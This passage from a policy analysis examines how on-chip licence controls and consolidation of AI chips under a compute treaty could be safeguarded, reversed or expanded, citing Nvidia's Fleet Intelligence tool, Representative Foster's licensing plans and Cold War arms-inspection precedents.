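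China has since moved to reduce its dependence. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the measure as in force, with no end date. Beijing also wants to help Huawei and other domestic chip makers, so the ban doesn't prove that it was worried about hidden controls.

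Trade in American chips has not ended, and Chinese organisations evidently still want them, whatever their government says about the chips' safety. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips in the third quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 150 documents found Chinese projects worth over $3 billion that involved restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included state-owned companies and universities, though the total counts plans and contracts as well as finished installations.

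The reaction shows that China would be very unlikely to accept a treaty under which only Americans could sign licences. Consolidation would be a more equal exchange, because each government would keep its chips on its own soil and admit the other's inspectors, and neither could switch off the other's data centers from abroad. Both governments could accept on-chip controls only if they shared control of the key that signs the licences.

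### Requiring several signatures

Under the arrangement that Petrie and colleagues suggest for their guarantee processors, a chip would accept a new rule only if it had at least five of seven signatures. This would prevent one government, or one company under its orders, from secretly tightening the rules for everyone or loosening them for itself.

Requiring several governments to sign is a poor safeguard for chip licences, because a chip stops working when too few of them sign its renewal. Raising the number of signatures required lets a smaller group of governments block a renewal.

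| Signatures needed to renew, out of seven | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | One ally can keep a cheat's chips running |
| 4 | 4 | Any four governments can decide either way |
| 5 | 3 | Three governments can stop another country's chips |
| 7 | 1 | Any one government can stop every chip |

If only the United States and China could sign licences, each licence would need either one signature or both. If both were required, either country could stop all licensed chips, including those in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute. If one were enough, each could keep its own chips running after breaking the limit. Avoiding both problems would require adding other governments as signatories, which the United States and China might resist for the same reasons they would want a council of two.

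A treaty could set different thresholds for different decisions. Seven governments might require five signatures to adopt a stricter rule but only two for an ordinary renewal. A chip would then stop only if six of the seven refused to renew it. This would protect hospitals and small countries well from shutdowns, but two friendly governments could keep a cheater's chips running.

Cryptographers worked out how to split signing power decades ago, but no AI chip on sale requires signatures from several governments. A chip maker would have to design that requirement in, and the governments would have to trust the maker not to hide an extra key of its own in the hardware.

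### Open firmware, fixed rules and shared custody

Publishing the firmware would help expose hidden functions, because independent engineers could read the code and an owner could use attestation to confirm that a chip was running the published version. The maker could still sign a special version for one customer unless chips accepted only versions on a public list, and reading the firmware would not reveal a back door in the circuits. Nvidia lets customers read the code of its Fleet Intelligence tool, but that tool only monitors chips. Nobody has yet built a treaty control whose firmware outsiders could examine.

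Makers could instead fix some rules permanently when they manufacture a chip. Petrie and colleagues' permanent set of permitted uses would guarantee, for example, that groups of up to 16 chips kept working whatever any government decided. This would protect small owners from being cut off, even if all the signatories agreed to do it. It would also prevent the signatories from lowering the exemption when better algorithms make 16 chips more dangerous. Makers already sell chips with built-in limits, but limits meant to be permanent can be broken, as when an engineer unlocked a cryptocurrency-mining card for $8.

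Joint custody is the equivalent of several signatures for declared facilities. Inspectors from two or more governments could seal the equipment together, share control of the gates, and require everyone's consent before a chip left. That would make it hard for the host to remove chips quietly or for one government's inspectors to copy data unseen. The United States and the Soviet Union watched missile plants in this way, but governments haven't yet tried it at an AI data center. Joint custody can't stop the host from seizing the equipment openly, because its police can break the seals and escort the inspectors out.

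Combining the methods could give a host country less reason to seize the chips, because they would soon stop working when licences signed by other governments expired, unless the host could break the controls. Those governments could stop the chips but couldn't use them. This works best when the host doesn't control the chips' keys. American companies own most of the world's leading AI computing power and would also sign the firmware for most of it, so the United States would have both the buildings and the keys for those chips unless it gave up some of the signing power.

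Courts and legislatures could limit abuses that technical measures miss, such as refusing to renew the licences of a president's critics. The Center for American Progress wants any government restriction on an AI model to come with public disclosure, a right to go to court and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn it. Anthropic, which complied with the June order, also asked for a transparent and fair process set out in law. Congress has not enacted one. The same rules could apply to chip licences, with the authority required to publish each refusal and its reason, and the chip allowed to keep working during an appeal. A cheat would then appeal every refusal to keep its chips running, so the court would have to decide before they could finish a forbidden run, which would take about 28 hours at a site with 10,000 chips and a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

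## Whether the controls can be undone, and whether they grow

A court can correct an unfair refusal of a licence, but it can't end a whole system of controls. A compute limit might become unnecessary, perhaps because researchers learn to build capable models safely, or the treaty's members might abandon it. The inspectors' powers or the functions in the chips could then outlast the reason for them. They could also grow while the treaty is in force through function creep, which means using a control for purposes beyond the one that justified it.

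### Sending the inspectors home

To end consolidation, inspectors would remove their cameras and seals and leave, and anyone at the gate could see this. Large sites could restart quickly. In the example country, 120,000 of the 125,000 chips never moved, so their operators would only have to reconnect the pods.

The small owners who gave up their chips would wait longer. A university that takes back 64 H100s needs about 45 kilowatts to run the chips, plus power for cooling, and it may have turned the old server room into offices. Its hardware engineers may have found other jobs. If the treaty lasted as long as MIRI hopes, possibly for decades, the chips would be worthless. The university would then need permission to buy and run new chips more than it would need the old ones back.

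The register of clusters would also remain after the inspectors left. Any national law requiring owners to declare their chips would stay in force until the legislature repealed it. The host government could therefore keep every power it had gained over its own citizens even after foreign inspectors had publicly left.

### Switching off a function in a chip

Ending on-chip controls is faster, because the maker signs one new version of the firmware without the control and owners install it. Owners can't do this without the maker, because Petrie's licensing design blocks older firmware to stop cheats, and this would also stop honest owners from going back to a version without the licence check.

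An owner could test whether the licence check is off by disconnecting a chip, letting its last licence run out and seeing whether it still computes. If it does, the check is inactive at that time, but the chip still has its secret key and meter, and a later signed file could restore the check. Attestation could confirm that the chip runs the published version, but only if the maker's hardware can be trusted, and a rival government would mostly have to take the maker's word for that.

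Owners of today's chips could protect themselves by refusing later updates, but CNAS's security module would not let them refuse. If governments ended the licence check but kept updates compulsory, owners would still be exposed to whatever update the maker signed next.

Neglect would also have different effects under the two methods. If governments stopped paying inspectors, inspections would stop but the chips would keep running. If they closed the licensing office without first removing the licence requirement from the chips, every chip would stop running when its licence expired.

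### What an expiry date would have to do

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. For consolidation, the clause would have to end the duty to declare chips and require governments to return the chips or pay for equal capacity, and to delete the register and any copies of code and data. It should probably release the small clusters first, because they are so slow compared with the largest site that releasing them early would add little risk if other governments were still deciding whether to extend the treaty.

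An expiry date in a legal text isn't enough to end on-chip controls, because the firmware will keep enforcing them after that date. A designer could build the date into the chip, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't turn forward to end the controls early. The chip could instead drop the controls after a year without a message from the treaty body, but a cheat could then disconnect it and wait out the year.

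A more workable method would be for the maker to sign a version of the firmware without the control before the treaty began. Several governments would hold it in joint custody and publish it on the expiry date unless members voted to extend. Anyone who stole the file could remove the control from every chip early, so it would need as much protection as the signing key. The released firmware could also burn one of the chip's permanent fuses, so that no later version could restore the control. That would reassure owners, but governments couldn't control those chips this way again if the danger returned. Regulators don't yet license the operation of any AI chip, so nobody has tried either step.

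### How a new use would arrive

Suppose a government wanted treaty inspectors, whose job is to count chips, to also look for companies that train models on pirated books. The inspectors would have to read the training data, which would require new rules and the operator's cooperation, so the operator would notice and could object. If the task needed a new sensor, inspectors visiting five sites a month would take four months to install it at all twenty of the example country's smaller sites.

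Inspectors' records are easier to reuse. The power readings they collect to detect hidden training also show how busy a company is. Once the technical body had passed its files to the American and Chinese governments, the operator wouldn't know if an official opened them for another reason. So limits on who keeps the records, and for how long, matter as much as limits on who enters the building.

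With updatable chip controls, a new rule arrives as a signed file. If chips had to install the latest firmware to renew a 30-day licence, the rule would reach every chip in the country within a month, without anyone visiting a site. If the maker had to publish each version, owners could see from the changed hash that the firmware was different. They would learn much less if the licensing authority began refusing renewals for a new reason, since that requires no change to the firmware.

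Chips already send data about their temperature and power use, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, argues that adding location would take "minimal technical change". The Fund uses this to argue against delaying the Chip Security Act, but the ease of adding functions is also a reason to expect more of them. An early example is that location checks would give the secure enclave a second function, a change that Dalton of the R Street Institute criticises.

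### Nvidia's monitoring tool, from optional to compulsory

The best recent example is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia turned from a service for customers into an export control tool in less than a year.

In August 2025 NVIDIA called controls wired into a chip a "permanent flaw" but accepted optional software. That December it announced the monitoring tool, which it presented as optional software. NVIDIA promoted the tool as a way to save power, find overheating machines and keep chips busy, and stressed that it could read data but not change how a chip worked. The company also repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking or kill switches. TechSpot reported that the tool's dashboard already showed the chips' physical locations.

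The general release followed in May 2026. Nvidia said the tool could now use attestation to check daily that nobody had altered a chip's firmware. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100. Nvidia still described the tool as a free service for owners.

When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October whether the tool could help prevent smuggling, the company didn't answer directly and called the diversion of its chips "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

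On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for "non-US Neocloud providers", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The stated aim is to combat smuggling and diversion by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The passage setting out the requirement gives no start date, end date or penalty for refusing. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about a fifth of the number that CoreWeave alone was estimated to hold at the end of 2025.

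Nvidia was under heavy pressure. Three days later, senators from both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled to China and the company's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's view that the new measures were a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

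Companies outside the requirement may adopt the tool too. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois hardware company with customers in Malaysia, said his company would gladly use it if that helped customers get approval for chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). If buyers need the software to get approval, it is effectively mandatory even if no rule requires it.

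### Foster's licences

Representative Foster announced his plan to make chips depend on licences alongside his plan to track them, rather than as a later step. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). The Commerce Department would have had six months to write them. He acknowledged that the start-up control would be harder to build. Ten days later he co-led the House version of the Chip Security Act, which covered only chip location.

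In November 2026 he returned to the other half with the licensing bill he plans for 2027. According to Newsroom America's summary, the licence check would come before a chip could "connect". The effect depends on what "connect" means. If it means joining other chips, an unlicensed chip could still work alone and private owners would lose little. If it means going online, the rule would affect every owner of an advanced chip, including those with only one. The bill's text will have to settle this and whether the requirement ever expires.

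### Is this creep?

Fleet Intelligence fits the definition. Nvidia first offered it to help customers run their machines, and now requires some of them to use it to satisfy American export auditors. A cloud company in Singapore that installed it in June for the temperature alerts could fairly complain about the change.

Nvidia can answer that it acted openly. It published the change, and the tool could already show location. The Commerce Department's purpose, keeping restricted chips out of China, hasn't changed since 2022, and only the means have become stricter. Foster's plan is a clearer case of open tightening, because he stated the goal before Congress had considered any tracking bill.

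Both descriptions are accurate and differ mostly in viewpoint. The more useful lesson for treaty design is that neither readable code nor Nvidia's promise about hardware prevented the change. Customers could read the tool's code, but they couldn't learn from it what Nvidia would later require. The promise remained literally true because Fleet Intelligence is software. Only a binding limit on how anyone may use the data would have prevented the change, and Nvidia had never offered one.

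Further growth in the controls could be harder to see. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* predicts that the tool will also help apply the November rules on remote access, although a chip's location can't show who rents it. Nvidia's statement treats location checks and remote access separately. Stopping chips would need a different kind of software, because the present version of the tool can't change a chip's settings.

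Legislators can also plan for controls to grow. According to CSIS, a draft of the Chip Security Act postponed slowing chips and collecting more data from them until after a feasibility study and a review, so owners would at least know when those measures would be considered.

### How arms inspections ended and widened

The 1987 missile treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's factory gates, set a time limit on inspections. They ended in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect, while the ban on the missiles continued until 2019. American inspectors stayed at one Russian plant, in Votkinsk, to monitor long-range missiles, but this required Russia's consent to a second treaty, START. They left when it expired in December 2009.

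Nuclear inspections show how such powers can widen. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up broader powers, which its board approved in 1997 as an "additional protocol" that each country must accept separately. Iran applied the protocol for several years, and when it stopped in February 2021, other governments knew at once.

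These precedents support the claim that inspections end visibly and widen slowly, since the IAEA needed six years and then each government's agreement to widen its own. They offer little evidence about small owners, because missile plants belonged to governments or their contractors, and no university had handed over equipment that it wanted back. The 1987 treaty also required the missiles it covered to be destroyed, while a lapsed compute treaty would leave working chips in well-equipped buildings. The missile inspectors had no access to anything like the training data and chatbot conversations that a declared facility would hold.

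### Fixed rules and rules that can change

Changing a chip by signed file also benefits its owner. A maker that discovers a flaw can repair a million chips without recalling them, and a government that set a limit too low can raise it the same day. Nvidia's objection to a "permanent flaw" applies to fixed controls, and Nvidia is right about those.

Policy on chip exports changes too quickly for rules built permanently into chips to be practical. In January 2026 the Trump administration moved some chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, as Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reported. In November it tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. If Nvidia had built the H200 so that it couldn't work in China, customers with official approval would have received useless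 hardware. Secure new chips also take so long to develop that a rule fixed in their circuits could be out of date before the first one shipped.

A fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a chip permanently allows groups of up to 16 to work without permission. If training efficiency triples each year, 16 chips could do training in four years that takes about 1,300 chips today. If efficiency grows 50% a year, they could do training that takes 81 chips today.

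The best compromise is probably to fix the kinds of rule a chip will accept and let treaty members update the numbers. The permanent part of the firmware could accept a new cluster size, FLOP total or licence length, and reject anything else, such as a list of forbidden models. Members could then adjust the limits as algorithms improve, but couldn't use the controls for an unrelated purpose. They also couldn't respond to a new way of cheating that needed a new kind of rule, and a flaw in the permanent part would last as long as the chip. Restricting the firmware also wouldn't stop the licensing authority from misusing its discretion over whose licences to renew.

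### Evidence to look for in 2027

Because the Fleet Intelligence software is open source, anyone can compare the version from before 30 November with the version foreign cloud companies must install. If the two are nearly identical, publishing the code gives owners almost no warning that the software will be put to new uses. During 2027 it will become clear whether Nvidia extends the requirement to American companies or adds an end date, and whether the Commerce Department uses the records for anything besides investigating diversion.

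A chip maker could test whether a control can be undone by installing a licence check on a few thousand of its own chips, removing it, and then secretly restoring it on 20 of them. If independent engineers found all 20 without the maker's help, governments would have much better reason to believe that a control was off. If they missed some, a treaty with on-chip controls would need the permanent fuse or something like it.

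To test whether consolidation can be undone, a few universities could lend their clusters to a declared facility for a year, then take them back and record how many months pass before the chips are working again. If it takes one or two months, the small owners' loss is mostly temporary. If many of the universities decide not to rebuild their server rooms, negotiators should treat consolidation as permanent and compensate the owners accordingly.
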